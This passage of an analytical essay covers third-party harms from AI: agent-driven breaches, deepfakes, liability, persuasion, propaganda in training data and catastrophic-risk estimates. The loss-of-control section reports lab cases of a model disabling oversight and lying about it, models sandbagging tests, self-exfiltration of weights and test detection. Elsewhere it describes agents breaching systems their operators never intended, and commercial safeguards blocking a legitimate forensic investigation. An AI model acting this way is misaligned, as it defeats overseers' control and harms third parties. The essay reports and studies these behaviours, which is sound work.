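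In this case, the system's user got what she wanted by harming other people. Competition between providers does nothing for the victims in such a case and may help the attackers. The freedom to switch that protects well-meaning users also lets a banned customer move to another company, or download a model and run it herself. Anthropic's ban was useful, but it applied only to Anthropic's own services.

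More such attacks came to light between September and December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident* reports that an outsider used AI agents to break into the systems of Chainalysis, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, and accessed the names and email addresses of its customers' staff. In December, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), the AI company Perplexity blocked an agent that was trying to steal its cloud credentials, while related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Spain's data protection agency is investigating a breach, made public in September, in which an AI agent allegedly worked out for itself how to reach records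 that may have included personal data.

People can also use AI to harm someone without breaking into a computer. In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, made without her consent, spread on the social network X. One post drew more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before X removed it. X then blocked searches for her name for a few days. Reporters at the technology site 404 Media traced some of the images to a group whose members used Microsoft's image generator, and Microsoft tightened its restrictions.

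Swift did not have to be a customer of X or Microsoft to be harmed this way. It took only photographs of her, and most people, singers or not, can't withdraw their photographs from the world. Part of the injury is her distress at knowing about the images, which resembles the prude's distress at the lewd man's reading. But such images can also get a woman harassed or fired even if she never sees them. A 2025 American law made publishing them a crime, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, which is a long time for a post that spreads as fast as that one did.

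### Why nobody can count the incidents

These cases show that AI systems harm third parties, but not how often. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against such incidents, keeps a list of publicly reported cases in which agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. The list excludes deliberate attacks such as the espionage campaign. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the list had 59 entries for July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

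OpenAI alone has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. One incident can affect several organisations, so this figure can't be compared directly with the number of publicly listed incidents, but the public list is probably far from complete. OpenAI's review covers billions of runs. If it had covered one billion and found 100 affected organisations, the rate would be one for every 10 million runs. Even a rate that low can affect many organisations when there are billions of runs, and it will change as the review continues. Many runs may also have had no way of reaching the outside world, in which case the rate among the rest would be higher.

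Several of the best-documented incidents happened in tests or training, where companies often remove safeguards on purpose. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could cut the rate at which its agents broke into infrastructure during the same hacking test by more than a factor of 100. Rates from tests may therefore greatly overstate the danger from ordinary customers' agents, and they cannot be used to estimate the danger from customers who set out to do harm.

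Companies also choose what to disclose, and one that searches its records and publishes the results can look worse than one that never searched. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving the country's government websites. Its agents may have behaved better, or it may have searched less thoroughly, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

Independent investigators help, but they depend on the company for access. OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly for fear of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders. METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst,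 according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens more such incidents across the major companies.

There is also some bias toward overstating AI's role. A security company gains customers when people worry about AI, and a company that has lost data may prefer to blame advanced AI rather than its own poorly maintained software. Kwon told the inquiry that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated".

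### Making developers pay

Perhaps outsiders don't need a say in how companies build or test AI if they can sue afterwards. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it did would take as much care over strangers as over its customers, and nobody would have to negotiate beforehand. Liability has an advantage over agreement here because a court doesn't need the developer's consent.

How much care it produces depends on what the developer expects to pay. Suppose an activity has a chance p of causing harm H, the victims can trace the harm to the developer with probability d, and the developer has assets of A. Its expected payment is

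dp × min(H, A)

The table uses invented figures, with a 1 per cent chance of harm and assets of 100.

| Harm | Chance of tracing it | Expected harm | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 10 | 0.5 |

A developer that cares only about money will spend no more than its expected payment on preventing the harm. In the second row, a court could restore the incentive by doubling the damages whenever it catches someone. In the third, the developer would refuse to spend 2 on a precaution that would save other people 10, and higher damages wouldn't change that, because it can't pay more than it has.

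Tracing such harms is already difficult. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it didn't know whose model was behind it, and Services Australia didn't know that anyone had broken in. Both found out from OpenAI. Heavy liability might make a company less willing to look for such incidents or admit to them. The Australian government seems to recognize this. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that, under the government's plans, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This protection would encourage honesty but weaken the deterrent.

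Tracing harm to a particular model may not determine who should pay. Tran imagines a South-East Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a model an American company has published for anyone to use. If the chatbot gives patients false information, they have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but the law has not settled whether the American company owes them anything.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines the problem using the law and economics of agency, which deal with people who act on someone else's behalf. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. If the agent harms somebody along the way, either the user or the companies that built it might be responsible. People usually keep human agents in line with pay, supervision and the threat of penalties. Kolt doubts that these will work as well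 on software whose decisions nobody can interpret and which acts at a speed and scale nobody can follow. He argues for new technical and legal arrangements to make agents' activities visible and to establish who is liable. Without that visibility, victims would often struggle to hold anyone liable.

Borders make claims even harder. Tran points out that countries differ in which law they apply, how much compensation they allow and how capable their courts are. A victim in a country with weak courts and few insurers may get nothing for an injury that would bring a large payment elsewhere. Even Australia has struggled, despite its good courts. According to HeadTopics, the Medicare breach broke no existing law, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

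In November 2026 the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and mandatory security standards. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government is also considering making it an offence to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm. OpenAI will probably take such a law seriously because it wants to do business in Australia. A developer with no customers, staff or property there would have much less reason to, though its agents could reach the same websites.

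The largest harms could exceed what any company can pay, and after an extinction-level disaster nobody would be left to sue. The nuclear industry faces a milder version of this problem. Private insurers cover reactor accidents up to a limit, and governments often cover losses above it. Tran is uneasy about extending this arrangement to AI because taxpayers would underwrite a private risk without the clear public benefit that vaccines provide.

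Tran discusses several legal devices that could help. Strict liability makes a company pay without proof that it was careless. Channelling assigns liability to one party in the supply chain, so that victims don't have to work out which party was at fault. A common fund, to which all developers contribute, could compensate people even when nobody can identify the model that caused the harm. Any country can adopt these rules for the companies it can reach, so liability can replace prior consent where victim and developer share a court. To cover harm that crosses borders, governments would first have to agree on who pays into the fund and whose courts decide, and each would be tempted to spare its own developers. Tran doubts they will agree while they regard AI as an arms race.

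### Leaving victims to defend themselves

Potential victims could instead protect themselves. Kwon suggested to the Australian inquiry that organisations there invest more in securing their websites. This is sensible advice, because some attackers will use models that no developer or court can control. But the people at risk would then have to pay for protection against someone else's activity.

Defence can work. Perplexity stopped its attacker, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI systems before OpenAI got in touch. Hugging Face then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, instead of the days it would normally have needed. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. So the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on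 its own computers.

Few organisations could have done the same at short notice. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's account asked whether a smaller model would be good enough for people without expensive hardware. Another replied that four small machines could run GLM-5.2 and would not cost a fortune. That may be true, but an organisation also needs staff who can set up such a system beforehand and respond at a weekend, when this attack took place.

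Services Australia's security centre operates around the clock but missed the breach in June, and the agency took more than 30 hours to notice OpenAI's email. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected weakness and now take about ten hours.

One organisation's defences also affect others. When OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had found to the maker of the software they exploited, every user of that software stood to benefit from the repair. Carelessness affects others too. The agents got into Hugging Face partly with credentials that some of its users had left exposed on the internet, so its safety depended on people it did not supervise. An attacker who meets a strong defence may also move on to a weaker target, in which case some of the first organisation's security spending only shifts the harm to someone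 else.

Defending every possible victim can also cost much more than containing the danger at its source. Suppose a developer could spend 10 to contain its agents, while each of 100 organisations could spend 1 to keep them out. Self-defence would cost 100 in total, but a developer that bore none of the harm would have no financial reason to spend the 10. The organisations would gain by paying for containment together, but each would be tempted to let the others pay, like the ten towns that wanted a filter for the factory.

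If defenders need AI to keep up with AI-driven attacks, people and organisations that refuse to use it are more exposed than before. Without AI, Hugging Face would have taken days longer to understand the attack. Money buys hardly any defence against some other harms. Taylor Swift could afford any lawyer or security consultant, but the images still reached millions of people before anyone took them down.

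## Studies of AI and the shared information environment

The fake images of Taylor Swift harmed one identifiable woman, while a false claim about when the polls close has no particular target. Such a claim can harm a voter who never hears it, because a different candidate becomes mayor if enough of her neighbours believe it and miss the vote.

False information is harder to escape than smoke. A family that moves away from a smelter stops breathing its fumes, even if their old neighbours still breathe them. Someone who deletes her chatbot ends her direct exposure, meaning what she reads and hears from AI herself, but she is still exposed through the voters, buyers and officials around her who use theirs.

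Suppose a mayor leads by 5,100 votes to 4,900, and half of her supporters talk to a chatbot that favours her opponent. If one in 25 of these users switches sides, 102 votes move to the opponent, who wins by 5,002 to 4,998. A resident who refuses to use the chatbot protects only her own vote from its influence.

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42 per cent of those users search for information with them. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports an audit of seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9 per cent of the services' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent could have led someone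 to miss a deadline or skip a required step.

In an audit of chatbots' answers to voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one question in three, and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic objected that the auditors had partly used a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The auditors replied that Claude's ordinary website gave comparable results. If they are right, a voter could get much more reliable information by switching from Claude to ChatGPT, but her neighbours might not switch. The audit didn't measure how many people acted on the wrong answers.

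### How much of the web is machine-made

Estimates of how much text AI has written depend on software that looks for typical patterns, and this software makes mistakes. Let f be the share of pages it flags, e the share of human-written pages it flags wrongly, and h the share of AI-written pages it catches. The simplest estimate of the true share is

(f − e) / (h − e)

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated how often human writing is wrongly flagged as AI text, using pages collected before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of the old English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of the old pages that mixed English with another language. If it catches 72.5 per cent of AI text and flags 30 per cent of pages in both groups, the true share of AI text would be about 38 per cent for the English-only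 pages and 3 per cent for the mixed ones.

Visokay and colleagues applied two detectors and a more elaborate correction to 5.1 million pages from a public web archive. They estimated that 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had risen by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) got a much lower figure from the same archive in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center. Using one of the same detectors, they found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues put the share for English-only pages at 33 per cent. Missed pages can't explain the whole gap. If Pew's detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human pages and missed just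 over a quarter of AI pages, correcting for both errors would raise Pew's figure only to about 13 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in how much editing each study counted and which pages it included.

The share is higher among new articles. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* puts it at about half of those in English, with little change since early 2025. Graphite, a marketing firm, used three detectors and tested them on articles written entirely by AI, which are easier to detect than AI drafts that a person has reworked. If AI kept writing half of new articles, its share of all pages would keep rising, but that alone wouldn't explain why the share is now rising faster.

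None of these figures measures what people read. Graphite says that AI-written articles mostly do not appear in Google and ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of a dog-walking service and a hair salon, but on 11.6 per cent of pages from the most central ones. AI text is also not necessarily false. According to infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2026), a study by Jonas Dolezal and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the spread of AI text had made the web less accurate or less varied in style. This result doesn't prove there was no effect, but it is a reason not to treat every AI-written page as pollution.

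The share of images made by AI varies between platforms. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) found that AI had made about 12 per cent of the images in X posts about the 2024 American election, but about 1 per cent of the text. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined top search results in Spain, Germany and Poland and found synthetic images in about 25 per cent of results on TikTok and 5 per cent on Instagram.

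### Whether AI changes minds

Conversations with AI might change the outcome of an election. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

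| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI | about 14 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. But they took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

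Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to suspect a conversation partner of lying when more of its claims were false. Scepticism may therefore protect readers less than they think. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

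Most of the change in attitudes faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

The strongest evidence about elections comes from a study in *Nature* in which chatbots argued for real candidates. *Voters can be rapidly swayed by AI chatbots* (2025) reports samples of more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully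 shift political opinions, studies find*, report that about one voter in ten in those two countries switched to the chatbot's candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

David Rand, a senior author of the study, told AFP that voting intentions aren't votes, and that a third of the American effect remained after a month (*AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). In the invented mayoral race, a third of the 102 votes is 34, so the mayor would win by 5,066 to 4,934. The same conversations could still defeat her if they took place the night before the election and her own campaign wasn't using a chatbot too.

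These experiments also paid people for their attention. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent more than 3 million texts before the 2026 midterms, which led to about 35,000 conversations with voters, or one for every 86 texts. If one in 25 of those voters changed sides, the firm would have moved about 1,400 votes across all its campaigns, and fewer if the effect had faded by election day. That many votes could decide a close local race but probably not a national one.

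Researchers also disagree about how much conversation adds to AI's persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking to an AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a message it had written. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive messages nor ones tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Distrust may also make AI less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was biased.

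Heavy exposure may also be concentrated among people who have already made up their minds. Gregory Eady and colleagues studied Russia's campaign on Twitter during the 2016 American election and found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures. Strong Republicans saw the most, and the researchers detected no meaningful effect on attitudes or voting. *Synthetic Politics* found that 10 per cent of the people who shared images supplied 80 per cent of the AI-made ones, but that figure doesn't show who saw them.

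How reassuring this concentration is depends on the aggregation rule. An election adds up votes, so a few thousand committed readers of propaganda hardly change the result. But one official who acts on a false report, or one reader who turns violent, can harm many people who never saw the material.

All these experiments measured changes in the participants but did not track what they later told their friends, so the size of the effect through other people mostly has to be inferred. It could be larger than the direct effect suggests, because Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from people we know can be unusually effective. A friend who repeats a chatbot's claim may also not say where she got it.

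### Propaganda in chatbots' answers

Propaganda can also reach people who never visit the site that published it, if a chatbot learns it in training or finds it in a web search. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Yet The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, as Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

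NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network, and they repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower rate after putting 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots in Manchester and Bern. Five per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

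Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns mostly propaganda. This may help explain why the audits' results differ. NewsGuard chose stories that the network had spread, and some may have had little other coverage. Both audits used few questions, and neither rate measures how often ordinary users get such answers. If data voids are the main cause, newspapers could reduce the problem by covering these subjects, even if nobody removes the propaganda.

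There is stronger evidence that state media influence chatbots through their training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Chinese-language documents in a public training dataset with news that the Chinese state had written or selected. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with this news, 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

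They then trained Llama 2, a small open model, further on this material. After it was trained on 6,400 government-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. Commercial chatbots also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, chatbots gave more favourable answers about governments with more control over the media when users asked in the country's own language.

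Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each result has other possible explanations. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China, and extra training on a small model could exaggerate the influence that the same articles would have in a far larger dataset. But several commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that their developers all trained on it. Users who switch between these companies may therefore avoid less of the bias than they expect. Those who speak English might avoid more of it by asking in English.

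### How much partial exits help

People can keep using the internet and still avoid some of what is on it. The table gives rough estimates of how much of the unwanted material would remain.

| Partial exit | Evidence | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| Reading .gov sites instead of .com sites | AI text on 5.8% of pages instead of 29.5% | 0.2 |
| Searching Instagram instead of TikTok | Synthetic images in 5% of results instead of 25% | 0.2 |
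| Skipping posts with an AI label | Platforms label 20–50% of the riskiest AI posts | 0.5–0.8 |
| Blocking known propaganda sites | A blocklist misses most of the propaganda | Over 0.5 |

The first two rows come from Visokay and colleagues and from *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*. Both studies compared places but did not follow people who moved between them. Someone who leaves TikTok may spend that time on a site with more AI images, or go back to TikTok when a friend sends a video.

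The figures for labels come from *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). Its researchers examined 500 posts on four platforms and judged that AI had made or altered at least part of 177 of them. They found the riskiest posts by searching for terms related to dangers to society. Labelling only some AI images may be worse than labelling none if people take a missing label as a sign that an image is real.

Propaganda is hard to filter by source because it spreads to other sites. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders judged 2,183 search results in nine languages and found much of the Russian propaganda on mainstream sites, which blocklists don't cover. Developers can instead filter a model's training data, which protects users who don't know there is a problem. TildeOpen's developers, for example, removed the Pravda network and other sites under European sanctions. But in Waight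 and colleagues' study, only 12 per cent of the documents that matched Chinese state media came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would have left the other 88 per cent in place.

A closed community, such as a forum whose members vouch for each other, could in principle keep out nearly all AI text, though members may still paste in what a chatbot told them. But if the people who check claims most carefully move to private forums, the public network loses its best critics, as the public schools did in Hirschman's example.

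Even a very good filter reduces only direct exposure. Suppose a share a of the harm comes from what a person reads herself, and a filter leaves her with a share r of that part. Her residual exposure is then

s = ar + (1 − a)

If r is 0.2, she can escape most of the harm from bad health advice but little of the harm from election falsehoods. If 90 per cent of the harm from health advice comes from following it herself, her residual exposure to that harm is 0.28. If only 10 per cent of the harm from election falsehoods comes through her own beliefs, her residual exposure to it is 0.92. These shares are invented. With them, even a perfect filter can't bring the second figure below 0.9, because the other 90 per cent of the harm doesn't come through her own beliefs.

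### Whether this argument permits censorship

If other people's beliefs can harm someone who has stopped listening, a government could claim that it must control what everyone else hears in order to protect her. This argument is more dangerous when applied to speech than to smoke. A voter who changes her mind after hearing a true and relevant argument also affects everyone who must live with the election result. If that effect counted as a spillover requiring consent, nobody could campaign for anything, much as every disliked habit would become a public bad if moral objections counted as harms.

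Censorship can also distort the information it is supposed to correct. Waight and colleagues point out that a state can shape training data by removing criticism as well as by publishing praise. A government with the power to delete false political claims could do the same, and it would be judging claims about itself.

Rules about the origin of a message or image avoid some of this danger. CBS News reports that most American states don't require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with AI. A law requiring this would apply equally to true and false messages and to both parties, and no official would have to decide who was right. It could also let senders remain anonymous as long as they disclosed that a machine wrote the message, which would matter to dissidents.

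Such rules are easier to defend when senders disclose their own use of AI than when someone else has to guess. Visokay and colleagues describe a dispute over the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing. A journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of the winning story, and the organisers put it under review. The story's author denies using AI, and the matter remains unsettled. Officials would also have to decide how much help from AI counts, since a writer who uses it to correct her spelling is still the author.

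Disclosure may do little to weaken persuasion, however. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. A voter who knows she is texting with a machine can stop replying, but if she continues, she may be just as likely to change her vote. A state can also impose a disclosure rule much more easily on campaigns within its borders than on a foreign website whose operators want chatbots to repeat its stories.

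## Expert judgement on catastrophic AI risk and places of refuge

Some AI researchers fear harms that nobody could reverse, such as an engineered pandemic or AI systems that people can no longer switch off. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of this kind, so researchers cannot compare past cases as they did with rivers and treaties. They have to rely on experts' estimates, tests of what AI systems can do, and scenarios of what might happen.

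### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In one question, they asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very high figures.

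Other respondents answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI, and their median was higher, at 10 per cent. AI can't be more likely to cause such a disaster through a failure of control than to cause one at all, so the answers probably depended partly on the wording. Only about 15 per cent of the invited researchers took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

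*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports that an audience at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question before the event. People who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are not a typical sample, though AI had also improved a lot in the two years between the surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought AI experts together in 2022 with "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events. After months of debate the two groups still disagreed by a factor of about eight. The table sets their medians beside some individual estimates. Those of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The two most recent come from Klainerman (2026), in *Will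 AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Dario Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | 10–25% |
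| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | AI turns out catastrophic | 20% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction, no date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI, 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

These figures refer to different outcomes and periods, so averaging them would be meaningless. Williams's figure is second-hand and assumes nobody acts. Journalists and campaigners have more reason to repeat a striking estimate than a dull one, so the individual figures in circulation are probably biased upward.

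Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid. Nobody has past cases or an accepted theory from which to estimate the chance of extinction by AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a year or two, which may not make them good at answering this one.

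That is a good reason not to read much into the difference between 5 and 15 per cent, but it doesn't show that the chance is negligible. Even a small chance matters when the harm is this large, since a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

### What tests of AI systems can show

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tests of existing AI systems with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries. It describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts think this is implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction. Bengio chaired the report, Kapoor belonged to its writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser, so people who know the same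 evidence well still disagree about this risk.

People could lose control of an AI system only if it had the ability to undermine their control, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to do harm. Researchers have seen partial signs of the first two in laboratories. One model, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. Others scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In another experiment, a model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own weights (the numbers that make it work). But the models tested could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers in the real world.

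Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. The later attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is more worrying than a simulated escape, but it was still far from loss of control because people detected the agents and stopped them.

Test results can overstate or understate a model's risk. Researchers often design tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results may reflect odd instructions that no customer would give. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and one that behaves well for that reason could look safer than it is.

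The evidence on biological weapons has a similar gap. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This does not prove that the models would help. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 warning from an international group of scientists that AI is lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill, and it is hard to tell how much of an obstacle these are.

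Scenarios can explore possibilities that tests can't cover. Bengio and colleagues include four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. These can help a government check whether its plans would work in several futures, but a detailed story about a catastrophe isn't evidence that the catastrophe is likely.

### If AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, is the most developed alternative to the catastrophic view. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change society over decades. Companies can invent things quickly, but hospitals, banks and power stations are slow to trust new tools with anything important, and regulators often require this caution. However clever an AI system is, it can do only what its access to money, machines and networks allows, and people can limit that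 access.

They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by making models refuse harmful requests. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't reveal whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords. An email filter is better placed to catch the theft because it can check where the message came from and where its links lead.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering quickly. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because everyone would then depend on a few companies and society would get less practice at defending itself.

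If they are right, worldwide agreement is much less necessary. A country can secure its hospitals' computers and stockpile medicines without asking anyone else, and this reduces its losses much as moving does for someone who dislikes her town.

But some of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises look weaker than they did in 2025. People have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, although using a chatbot is very different from letting one run a power station. The intrusion into Hugging Face happened during a test, so hospitals' and banks' caution about adopting AI would not have prevented it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that Hugging Face's defences detected the attack and that the company recovered. The disagreement is about whether the worst failures will also leave people time to recover. If they do, society can learn from each one and improve its defences, but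 a virus that killed most of the people it infected before anyone had a vaccine would leave little chance to do so.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that organisations invest too little in resilience because others get much of the benefit. Companies' safety policies focus on preventing failures and neglect how to respond together when prevention fails. Mengesha proposes that organisations tell each other in advance which warning signs they would act on and how they would decide what to do. This would still require an agreement, but one much easier to reach than a ban on dangerous AI.

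### Places of refuge

People who can't prevent a catastrophe might try to escape it. Researchers have studied this most closely for nuclear war, in which soot from burning cities could dim the sun and ruin harvests for years. In a 2022 study in Risk Analysis, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 38 island countries on 13 factors that would help them survive, such as food production. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did best.

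New Zealand is far from likely targets, the ocean would moderate the cooling there, and its farms normally produce much more food than its people eat. A person who moved there would have a residual exposure well below 1. It would still be above 0 because the country relies on imports and has refined no oil since its only refinery closed in 2022. Australia has even more food to spare, but its alliance with the United States could make it a target.

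Even a good refuge has limited room. If New Zealand could feed twice its present population of about 5 million, it could take in another 5 million people, or roughly one in every 1,600 people in the world. Boyd and Wilson mainly consider whether enough people and industry would survive somewhere to rebuild civilisation, and an island can serve that purpose even if most people have no refuge.

Distance can help in a pandemic too, if the border closes in time. In 1918 a ship from New Zealand brought influenza to Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the population. American Samoa, on neighbouring islands, kept infected ships out and had no deaths. The two territories were about equally remote, so quarantine explains the difference in deaths. Boyd and Wilson also ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest in an earlier study of refuges from extreme pandemics.

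An engineered pandemic could be harder to keep out. The virus might spread for weeks before anyone fell ill, or an attacker might release it in several countries at once, including islands. An island that closes its border in time protects its residents by turning other people away, so anyone who hasn't moved there before the outbreak can't take refuge there when they need it.

Distance offers almost no protection against a cyberattack. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine, and it disabled companies around the world within hours. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost nearly all the servers that controlled access to its network. It was able to rebuild because one server in Ghana had survived, protected by a power cut that had taken it offline rather than by its distance from Ukraine. Exposure depends mostly on what a person or place is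 connected to, so a remote island that pays for imported food through online banks is still exposed.

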